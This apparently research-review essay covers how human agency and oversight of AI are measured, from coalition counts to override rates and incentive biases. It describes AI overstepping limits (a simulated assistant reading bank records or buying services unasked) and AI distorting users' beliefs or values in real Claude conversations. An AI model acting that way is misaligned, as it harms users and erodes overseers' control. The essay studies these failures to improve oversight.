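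The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying to change authors' incentives. Its committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. A proof used to be reasonable evidence that its authors had done the thinking. The committee now wants separate evidence, so it requires a video of an author explaining each paper submitted to the 2027 conference.

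STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute talk on the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. The author must appear on screen and give the talk personally, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. An author who understands the paper can record the talk fairly quickly, but one who doesn't must first learn the material. The rule therefore increases the effort needed to submit work that nobody has studied, without banning AI.

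An author could still recite a script that an AI wrote, and reviewers can't ask questions during a recording. The rule also rewards being able to explain a proof, which is different from having checked it for errors. And it adds a reviewing task that people may skip, since the instructions don't require reviewers to watch the videos. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. Watching a 25-minute video for each would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. But authors can't be sure that nobody will watch, and even a small chance of rejection may make them prepare.

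The committee calls its policies experiments, and it will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. The last two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the rules, so they may have discouraged some authors despite the higher total. In the same year, STOC also limited authors to five papers each, ended anonymous submission and made every submission public. If reviewers see fewer papers that the authors can't explain, they won't know how much of the improvement came from the video.

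## How human agency is measured

Some researchers have built instruments to measure human agency, while others use records of how people work with AI. These methods measure very different things: who has a vote, what people do with their authority, how much control they want or feel they have, and how an AI assistant treats its user.

### Who has a vote

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to examine who could settle a decision. A decisive coalition is a group whose members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever anyone else wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced this idea, as *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020) recounts. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if any member left.

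Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority vote. Any three members who agree can settle a question. That makes 16 decisive coalitions: ten groups of three, five groups of four, and the whole committee. The ten groups of three are the minimal coalitions.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal coalitions, and their members. The table shows how the committee changes when an AI gains a vote.

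| Who decides | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Members in each minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 16 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Four people and an AI, which replaces the fifth | 16 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Five people and an AI, which becomes a sixth member | 22 | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| The AI alone, with five people advising it | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the AI replaces one person, the coalitions change in membership but not in number or size. Three people can still outvote the AI, but it decides whenever the four people split evenly. If the AI instead joins as a sixth member, three people are no longer a majority, so they need a fourth person or the AI.

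In the last row, every group that includes the AI gets its way, so the number of decisive coalitions rises to 32 even though the people have lost all their power. Moon and Boudreaux identify the end state of agency erosion as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. It matters who belongs to that coalition, because a committee of five people that requires unanimity also has only one.

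An AI can also gain power without a vote by controlling the agenda. Suppose the five people are hiring someone, and an AI first cuts 100 applications to three. The final vote still has 16 decisive coalitions, all of them human, but even a unanimous committee can't hire anyone the AI left out. To measure this power, an analyst would have to treat the shortlist as part of the decision and ask who could get each of the 100 applicants hired.

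These metrics measure what people could decide if they used their own judgement. If all five members of a committee approve an AI's advice without reading it, the committee still scores as fully human. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI's authority covers. Boudreaux is most interested in trends, because thousands of reasonable choices to delegate could together leave no human really deciding anything. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

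### What people do

An override rate alone does not show whether the overrides were correct, as Angelova and colleagues found with bail judges. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each override it 60 times, a rate of 6%. One corrects 40 errors and overturns 20 right answers. The other overrides at random, and on average corrects 3 errors and overturns 57 right answers.

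When people can only accept or reject a request, the approval rate is the share of requests they accept. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured this rate in an experiment where the right response to each request was fairly clear. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

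One group decided on every action. In another, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

| | Person decides every action | AI model decides some actions | Person sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
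| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about unrequested actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones. They were much more discerning than you would infer from their overall approval rate of about 73%.

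People who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved most of the actions the assistant asked about. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that decided every action remained statistically significant, but the difference from the group with the AI model did not. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group alone, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. In the group that decided every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

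The usual measure for drafts is the edit rate, which is the share of either drafts or words that people change. It is a poor measure of how much an edit matters, since adding "not" can reverse a letter's meaning while a complete rewording can leave it the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of conversations in which people asked Anthropic's Claude to write their romantic messages and seemed to send them with few or no changes. The transcripts don't include the messages people sent, so the edit rate is unknown. Some users in the study later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

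Researchers can measure effort by recording how long a person spends on each case and what information they open, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their fact-checkers, or by tracking which gauges a pilot looks at. These measures reflect scrutiny more closely than an override rate does, because they also cover cases where the person checked and agreed with the AI.

The time people have and the time they use are also different measures. A reviewer with ten seconds per case can't read a long file however much she wants to, so the limit reduces her capacity for control. If she has ten minutes and uses ten seconds, lack of time isn't why she leaves the file unread.

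### What people say they want and feel

Participants in Yan's experiment also rated how much control they felt they had. The ratings were high in all three groups and did not differ reliably, although one group had let through far more unrequested actions than the others. People's sense of control was therefore a poor indicator of how many unrequested actions they blocked.

Other surveys ask how much control people should have. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale, which rates how much human involvement a task needs.

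| Level | Role of the AI | Answer workers choose in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Does the whole task on its own | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | Needs minimal human input to perform best | Limited collaboration needed |
| H3 | Works as an equal partner, and the pair does better than either alone | Moderate collaboration needed |
| H4 | Needs human input to complete the task | Considerable collaboration needed |
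| H5 | Can't function without continuous human involvement | Essential collaboration needed |

A higher level of human agency isn't better in itself, since few people want to be closely involved in every routine task. Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they could do on a computer. They also asked 52 AI experts to rate what AI could do at the time, with at least two experts rating each task.

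Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts considered necessary for 47.5%, and experts chose the higher level for the remaining tasks, about a quarter. Equal partnership was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. Experts put 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents. Agreement among the experts was only moderate, and AI has improved a great deal since they gave their ratings.

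Shao and colleagues interpret the gap as workers wanting more agency than the technology requires. But the survey question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which depends on the task and the AI, not on what workers want. Someone who wants to be rid of a task but thinks AI would do it badly should answer H4 or H5. Part of the gap may therefore come from different beliefs about how good AI is. Among workers who spoke negatively about using AI, the most common concern was lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability.

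In a separate question, workers rated how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do the whole task. For 46.1% of tasks, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. These ratings are better evidence of what workers want, though workers who fear for their jobs may not answer frankly.

### Felt control in the laboratory

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. According to the 2021 study *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, losing this feeling may be one reason operators struggle to take over when automated equipment fails. The simplest way to measure the feeling is to ask people about it, but researchers have also looked for a measure that doesn't depend on what people choose to report.

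The best-known measure is intentional binding, a distortion in how people perceive time. When someone presses a button and hears a tone a moment later, she usually judges the gap to be shorter than if a machine had moved her finger and the tone had followed after the same delay. On the usual interpretation, the shorter the gap feels, the stronger her sense of agency.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used this effect to study automation. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab, with no particular skill at controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated plane. When another aircraft appeared on its path, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to activate it. A message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked after 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, and participants then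 estimated this delay.

The experiment had four levels of automation. At the lowest, participants chose a heading, entered it and pressed a button. At the second level the computer chose the heading, at the third it also entered it, and at the highest it did all three steps while participants watched. Each increase in automation made the delay seem longer. Participants also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, and those ratings fell with each increase.

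With full automation, participants timed the delay from a light and a sound rather than from their own button press, so full automation differed from the other three levels in more than the participants' degree of control. However, participants pressed the same button at those three levels, and their estimates still differed between them. A person may therefore feel less in control when a computer has made the decision, even if the person performs the final action. The effect was not significant at the shortest delay, and each person completed only nine trials at each level.

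Psychologists disagree about what binding measures. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* cites a large body of research in which binding usually occurs only when an effect follows a voluntary action, not when a person is watching or something else moves their body. This supports the view that intention produces binding.

Critics reply that much of this research had flawed methods. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites newer studies that found about as much binding without intended actions as with them. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* summarises a rival account, in which people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, whether or not anyone intended the effect. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*,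 also found that binding did not depend on whether people could predict which effect their action would have. This casts doubt on the theory that binding arises when the brain matches a predicted effect with the actual one.

The rival account doesn't easily explain the aircraft results, because pressing the button caused the manoeuvre at three of the four levels. But differences in attention might explain them, since someone who has just worked out a heading may pay less attention to time than someone who has only approved one, and so underestimate the delay.

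If binding reflected the sense of agency well, people with more binding should also report feeling more in control. Berberian and colleagues found a strong average correlation of −0.84 between estimated delay and felt causation. However, they calculated each person's correlation from only four points, and the level of automation affected both measures. The link is much less clear across people. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* reports no significant correlation between binding and a sense-of-agency questionnaire, either among patients or in the comparison group. Binding itself doesn't always appear. In the virtual-reality experiment reported in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, the gap seemed shorter after passive movements than after active ones at two of the three delays, the opposite of intentional binding.

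Binding may still be useful for comparing versions of a system with the same people, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular operator feels in control. *It's Not My Fault* reports that binding also shrinks when an action loses a person money.

### How AI assistants treat their users

AI developers can't easily observe whether their users feel in control, but they can test how their systems behave. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models on six behaviours they consider supportive of human agency. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another AI model graded the tested models' responses, starting each at ten points and deducting points for each fault.

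| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respecting an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
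| Encourage Learning | Helping a student reason without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result without having it explained directly. A response loses seven points for giving the complete solution and four for asking no guiding questions. A response with both faults scores zero, even if it is correct.

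Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but had the lowest score of any developer on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Scores also changed sharply between versions, from 93.5% on maintaining social boundaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 12.7% for the later Claude 4 Sonnet. These results cover models from 2025 and earlier, so they don't describe today's assistants.

The grades depend on contestable views about what supports agency. An experienced user may prefer a useful guess to a clarifying question, and an adult who asks for a recommendation may not feel more in control if the assistant withholds one. When 468 people graded a sample of the responses, they often disagreed with one another. The AI grader agreed with their average more closely than individual people did, so it was a reasonable substitute for a panel of ordinary people. This doesn't show that the criteria are right.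 Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise. The benchmark also covers only single exchanges with imaginary users, who never decide whether to follow the advice.

Sharma and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Since one can rarely tell someone's true values from a transcript, they mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects.

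Severe potential was rare. The most common type, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that a government is plotting against them. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

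The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting something they had done on Claude's advice. They found that users' actions had departed from their values in 0.018% of conversations and users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to mention it. The AI classifier may also make errors. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a difference of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

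Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Satisfaction ratings would therefore be a misleading measure of agency, at least by this definition. The definition also concerns outcomes rather than abilities, so someone who sends a message that misrepresents her feelings counts as disempowered even if she could easily have written a better one herself.

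### What each instrument measures

The table compares the instruments with formal authority, capacity for control, exercised control and felt control (a person's own sense of being in charge). No instrument measures capacity in full, because people may have had little reason to use all of it. Catching a known error does show that a person was able to catch it, which sets a minimum for their capacity.

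| Instrument | Formal authority | Capacity for control | Exercised control | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition metrics | Yes | No | No | No |
| Override, approval and edit rates | No | No | Partly, without showing whether the decisions were right | No |
| Share of known errors that people catch | No | A minimum only | Yes | No |
| Time per case and information opened | No | No | Partly, as a sign of effort | No |
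| Human Agency Scale | No | No | No | No; it records opinions about how much involvement tasks need |
| Ratings of control or responsibility | No | No | No | Yes |
| Intentional binding | No | No | No | Disputed |
| HumanAgencyBench | No | No; it grades AI conduct that might support it | No | No |
| Disempowerment patterns | No | No | Partly, from what users write | Partly, when users express regret |

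## How incentives bias measures of agency

Most of these instruments record what people do or say under their current incentives, so the readings can change when the incentives do, even if people's authority and skill stay the same. The override rate is the easiest example because simple arithmetic can separate its causes. The formula below is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a published study.

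### What goes into an override rate

Suppose a reviewer checks a share *s* of cases and accepts the rest unread. When she checks a case, she catches a wrong answer with probability *d*, as in the checking rule. She also sometimes rejects good advice, with probability *f*. If the AI error rate is *p*, then

override rate = *s* × [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

In 1,000 cases with *p* = 5%, *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 2%, the AI is wrong in 50 and right in 950. If the reviewer checks them all, she corrects 40 errors and overturns 19 right answers, which makes 59 overrides. She misses ten errors and introduces 19, so the final decision is wrong in 29 cases, compared with 50 if nobody had checked.

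| What changes | Overrides | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; she checks every case | 59 | 29 |
| Weak incentives: she checks 25% of cases | 15 | 45 |
| Better AI: *p* falls to 1%, and she still checks every case | 28 | 22 |
| A bonus for overriding: *f* rises to 6% | 97 | 67 |
| Lost skill: *d* falls to 0.6 and *f* rises to 4% | 68 | 58 |

Weak incentives cut overrides by three-quarters, although the reviewer can still do everything she could before. A better AI cuts them by half, although she works just as hard. Either change would look like a loss of control to someone tracking override rates over time, as Boudreaux recommends in the RAND interview. But losing skill raises the rate from 59 to 68, because the reviewer rejects more good advice.

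If the AI improves to *p* = 1% and the reviewer starts checking only half of her cases at the same time, overrides fall from 59 to 14. The better AI accounts for about 70% of that fall if you calculate its effect first, but about 35% if you calculate the effect of reduced checking first. Because the two effects multiply, there is no single correct way to divide the fall between them.

Knowing which overrides were right helps, but it still doesn't separate effort from skill. The reviewer who checks a quarter of her cases makes ten good overrides and about five bad ones. A colleague who reads every case but notices only glaring errors (*d* = 0.2, *f* = 0.5%) makes the same number of each. In the formula, *s* appears only multiplied by *d* or *f*, so a low *s* can produce the same counts as a low *d* and *f*.

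### When fewer overrides are better

When an AI gets 1% of cases wrong, a reviewer who checks 1,000 cases corrects eight of its ten errors but overturns about 20 right answers, which leaves about 22 wrong decisions. Approving everything would leave ten. Checking reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *p* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that she overturns. With this reviewer's *d* and *f*, the AI's error rate must be above about 2.4%. Below that, she gets more decisions right by approving everything than by reading carefully, and she saves effort.

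This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed error does ten times as much damage as a wrongly rejected answer, checking is worthwhile even at a 1% error rate, because correcting eight errors outweighs introducing 20. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer picks cases to check at random. If all 50 errors in the original example fall in a recognisable quarter of the cases, and she checks only those, she makes 44 overrides and leaves 14 wrong decisions, about half as many as if she had checked everything.

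The bonus for overriding has the opposite problem. It produces the highest override rate in the table and the worst decisions, 67 wrong compared with 50 if nobody had checked. The example may be slightly unfair to bonuses, because it assumes that a reviewer who becomes more willing to override catches no more errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring an AI as signal detection, in which a person collects evidence of a problem and acts once it passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. In the usual mathematical version, if lowering the threshold alone raises *f* from 2% to 6%, *d* rises from 0.8 to about 0.91. This gives just over 100 overrides and just over 60 wrong decisions, which is still worse than not checking.

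A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight is good. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about correction rates and recommends reading them alongside reviews of individual cases.

A more sophisticated approach compares the override rate with the AI's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for using AI in software security, lists this comparison among its indicators of vigilance. It also argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That suspicion is reasonable if the record is long enough. But if an AI is wrong in one of every 1,000 cases on average, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of its errors and never rejects good advice has about a 45% chance of making no overrides in 1,000 cases.

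An override rate that matches the AI's error rate can also mislead. If the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrides 50 of its answers at random, on average she corrects two or three errors and introduces 47 or 48, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 95. This would show up in the framework's other indicators, which include how many seeded errors reviewers catch.

### Which way other measures lean

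Other measures err in different directions. The table shows the most likely bias when people have little reason to check.

| Measure | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| Override rate | Understates capacity for control |
| Approval rate | A high rate makes capacity look lower than it is |
| Time spent | Understates capacity, but overstates scrutiny if people gain by logging more time |
| Self-reports of checking | Overstate exercised control |
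| Coalition counts | Overstate exercised control |

When a person can only accept or reject, the approval rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it has the same bias. It also depends on which requests reach the person. Suppose a user sees 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and rejects ten of the harmful ones and nothing else. Her approval rate is 99%. If software approves 900 of the harmless requests itself, she sees only the other 100. Her approval rate falls to 90%, which makes her look more vigilant, even though she rejects the same ten requests as before.

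Having an approval step can make human control look greater than it is, even when the reviewer has a strong incentive to be careful. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later command. And if the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks for approval, the request only notifies the person.

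Appeal rates for AI decisions have a similar bias. A low rate may mean that people accept the decisions, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns that they may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences.

Reviewers spend less time per case when their employer rewards speed. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI output among the things that undermine oversight. A reviewer with such a target may spend ten seconds on a file she could have assessed properly in five minutes. But if her employer pays by the hour, or starts to treat a long review as evidence of care, she gains by leaving files open, and time per case then makes her look more careful than she is.

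Surveys probably overstate how much people check, because saying you check takes no effort and sounds responsible. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered the question on checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, which could mean checking every answer or one in 50. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said never.

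Neither survey involved observing people at work, so neither shows how far these answers exceed actual checking. People's answers are also not always consistent. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), respondents slightly agreed on average that they often double-checked AI answers (3.41), but were about neutral on whether they skipped fact-checking unless something looked obviously false (3.12). Some may check often and others rarely, which the averages would hide.

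Surveys are more useful for learning what makes people check. In the same study, 38.9% of people said high stakes prompted them to double-check. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* described something close to the checking rule. They said they were more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would matter more, if the answer seemed illogical, or if they knew too little to judge it.

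Coalition counts don't measure whether members read what they vote on. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the groups that settle high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. An organisation could meet such a minimum with people who have neither the time nor any reason to disagree with the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a stricter rule, under which operators don't count as oversight if they lack the competence, information or time to do the job.

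Adding people can even reduce each person's incentive to check. In the claims example, when the AI's error rate is 5%, a check is worth $0.80 to the reviewer and costs her $0.50, so she checks. If her employer also requires a second person to approve each claim, and she catches 80% of the errors, only about 1% of the claims that reach the second reviewer are wrong. A check is then worth only $0.16 to the second reviewer, who approves everything unread. If each reviewer assumes that the other is checking, neither checks. A measure that counts the people who must approve each claim would show stronger human control, but the actual control is no greater and may be weaker. When Gaube and colleagues mapped out oversight in a hiring example, they found a similar risk that two official overseers could each leave the responsibility to the other.

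Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if needed, including whether it still has the expertise. This test would come much closer to measuring capacity for control, which their coalition counts don't measure.

### How researchers pay participants

Researchers also create incentives when they recruit people for experiments. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with the help of AI. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and eight did not mention payment. Most did not explain how the researchers had chosen the amounts, and only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results.

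A participant on flat pay has a financial reason to accept the AI's advice. One study in the review paid each person $2.50 regardless of performance. Someone who finishes the task in 20 minutes earns $7.50 an hour, while someone who accepts every answer and finishes in ten earns $15. If the second person follows a lot of wrong advice, the researchers will measure over-reliance under a payment scheme that in effect rewarded speed. Some participants will still try hard out of interest or pride, or because the website might exclude them for careless work.

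Bonuses don't necessarily solve this. Another study paid participants $1, plus $5 if they got over 65% of the answers right. If the AI in such a study is right on 16 of 20 questions, a participant who copies every answer scores 80% and collects the bonus, so she has no financial reason to look for the four errors. Paying for each correct answer would at least reward her for every error she corrected.

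Participants also respond to what they believe about their pay, but only five of the 97 studies discussed how researchers had explained the pay to them. In one study, researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn a $2 bonus for thoroughness, then paid it to everyone. The promise may have motivated participants as intended, but a reader who saw only the final payments would misjudge the incentive.

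Experiments with weak incentives probably make people look less capable of supervising AI than they would be with more at stake. These experiments don't necessarily exaggerate how much people over-rely on AI at work, because a job can discourage people from overriding AI more than a flat payment does. Kaur and colleagues found that the few studies that varied incentives reached different conclusions in different tasks, so there is no standard way to correct the results of studies that didn't.

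### Developers who avoid working without AI

Incentives also affect who takes part in a study and which tasks they submit. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem when measuring whether AI speeds up experienced software developers. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first study, which used data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

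METR started a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR regards these results as an unreliable signal, because more developers had become unwilling to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

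Suppose a developer has two equally common kinds of task, and both take ten hours without AI. With AI, one kind takes nine hours and the other takes two, so AI cuts her total time by 45%. If she submits only the first kind, because she doesn't want to spend ten hours on something AI could finish in two, the measured saving is only 10%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, though it says the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

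METR believes that cutting its pay rate from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to the refusals, although it considers developers' higher expectations of AI the main cause. The time records were also flawed, because developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR was studying productivity, but any measure of how well people work without AI would face the same difficulty. If the people who have lost the most skill are the most likely to refuse to work without it, the average among those who remain will overstate people's capacity. A refusal is only weak evidence of lost skill, though. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Someone who prefers an Uber may still be able to walk, and if offered $150 an hour, might agree to do it.

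### When nobody learns whether the advice was right

To judge whether an override was correct, someone has to find out the right answer. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a decision-maker who often can't. In their example, a doctor sees a machine's recommendation and then decides whether to order a biopsy. She learns whether the machine was right only if she orders one, so when she rejects a recommendation to do a biopsy, she never finds out whether she was correct, a problem they call verification bias.

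Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need a biopsy, and the doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than her own judgement. A better machine would recommend biopsies for 90% of the patients who need one and 10% of those who don't. A worse machine would recommend them for 70% and 20%. If the machine is the better kind and she follows its advice, she orders biopsies for 90 patients who need them and 90 of the 900 who don't.

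Each biopsy that finds disease multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Each needless biopsy multiplies those odds by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Since there are as many needless biopsies as useful ones, she steadily loses confidence in a good machine. Its greatest strength is that it correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, but nobody biopsies them, so in the model she learns nothing from them.

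Once her confidence in the machine is low enough, she goes back to her own judgement. She then orders some biopsies against the machine's advice and finds that it was right about many of those patients. Her confidence recovers and she follows the machine again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle repeats forever if cases that need action are rare enough, which in this example means fewer than about 23% of patients. If such cases are common enough, a doctor whose machine is worse than she is can become permanently convinced that it is better.

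Her override rate could therefore rise and fall for years while her skill, her authority and the machine all stayed the same. An observer might mistake these changes for shifts in how willing she was to defer to the machine. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary of the research, concludes that people who persistently override a machine don't necessarily distrust algorithms. They may just never have had the chance to learn how good the machine is.

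Incentives contribute to the problem because the doctor in the model does what seems best for her current patient. An extra biopsy might teach her something about the machine that would help later patients, but the current patient would bear the risk. Her hospital couldn't get this information by auditing her records, since it has biopsy results only for the patients she chose to test.

### Are incentives part of agency?

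A serious objection to treating incentives as a source of bias is that if nobody has any reason to check an AI's decisions, people have already lost control of them. A measure that shows no human control is then accurate rather than biased. For example, when an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, it doesn't help the patient that the doctor who signed the refusal could have read the file.

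An influential definition of oversight supports the objection. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees an AI effectively only if she can change what happens (causal power), knows enough about the situation (epistemic access), is in command of her own actions (self-control), and wants to reduce the risks (fitting intentions). By this definition, someone who meets the first three conditions but is unwilling to make the effort is not an effective overseer. Gaube and colleagues likewise list willingness, along with authority and skill, among the things that make a person capable of intervening.

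The objection is right about exercised control but wrong about capacity for control. A reviewer who approves everything unread exercises no control, whatever her reasons, and a measure of exercised control should reflect that. She may still have the capacity, even if she never uses it. Sterz and colleagues make a similar distinction, since they hold that the first three conditions are enough to make a person morally responsible. People can blame an unwilling reviewer for missing an error because she could have caught it.

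*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparable distinction for companies that use AI to develop AI. It separates oversight capacity, which includes expertise, staff and monitoring tools, from the oversight a company achieves. A company with the capacity may still skip oversight out of negligence or to save money. The paper also defines oversight demand, which is how much oversight the work needs, and focuses mainly on the gap between demand and achieved oversight. In the case where the AI error rate falls to 1%, a reviewer who stops checking exercises less control, but the work may also need less oversight, so the gap doesn't necessarily grow.

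Distinguishing capacity from exercised control matters in practice because shortfalls in each call for different remedies. The claims reviewer gains $20 from each error she catches. At an AI error rate of 1%, training her to catch every error would raise the value of a check only from $0.16 to $0.20, still well below its cost of $0.50. Higher stakes or easier checks would do more, and better work design might also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked part of AI oversight, and Sterz and colleagues expect variety, autonomy and feedback to increase overseers' motivation.

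Suppose a reviewer can no longer read a policy and catches only 5% of errors. If the AI's error rate is 5% and her stake is the same $20, a check is worth $0.05 to her. Her employer could get her to check by raising her stake to $200, but she would still miss 19 out of 20 errors, so either she needs training or someone else should do the job.

If a company disciplines staff for overriding an AI, it is unclear whether they lack the incentive to override it or the authority. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that only seem to exist, such as a stop button that doesn't work, from real options that are merely unattractive. An employee who would lose a small bonus by overriding the AI has a real option. If she would lose her job for any override, it is hard to say that she still has the right to decide, even if the company's rules give it to her. Boredom is also hard to classify. In a job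 so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the problem is self-control, and more pay may not fix it.

The distinction also becomes less clear over time, because skills fade without use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this as "Oversight degrades the overseer" and argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events where oversight matters most. Suppose the reviewer in the first example checks only a quarter of her cases for several years, and her chance of catching an error falls from 0.8 to 0.5. An incentive strong enough to make her check every case would have prevented about 16 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases at the start, but only four or five after those years.

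## Study designs that separate incentives from loss of agency

An override log records what reviewers did under one set of incentives. To find out what they could have done, researchers have to change the incentives or the advice and compare the results.

### Raising the stakes at random

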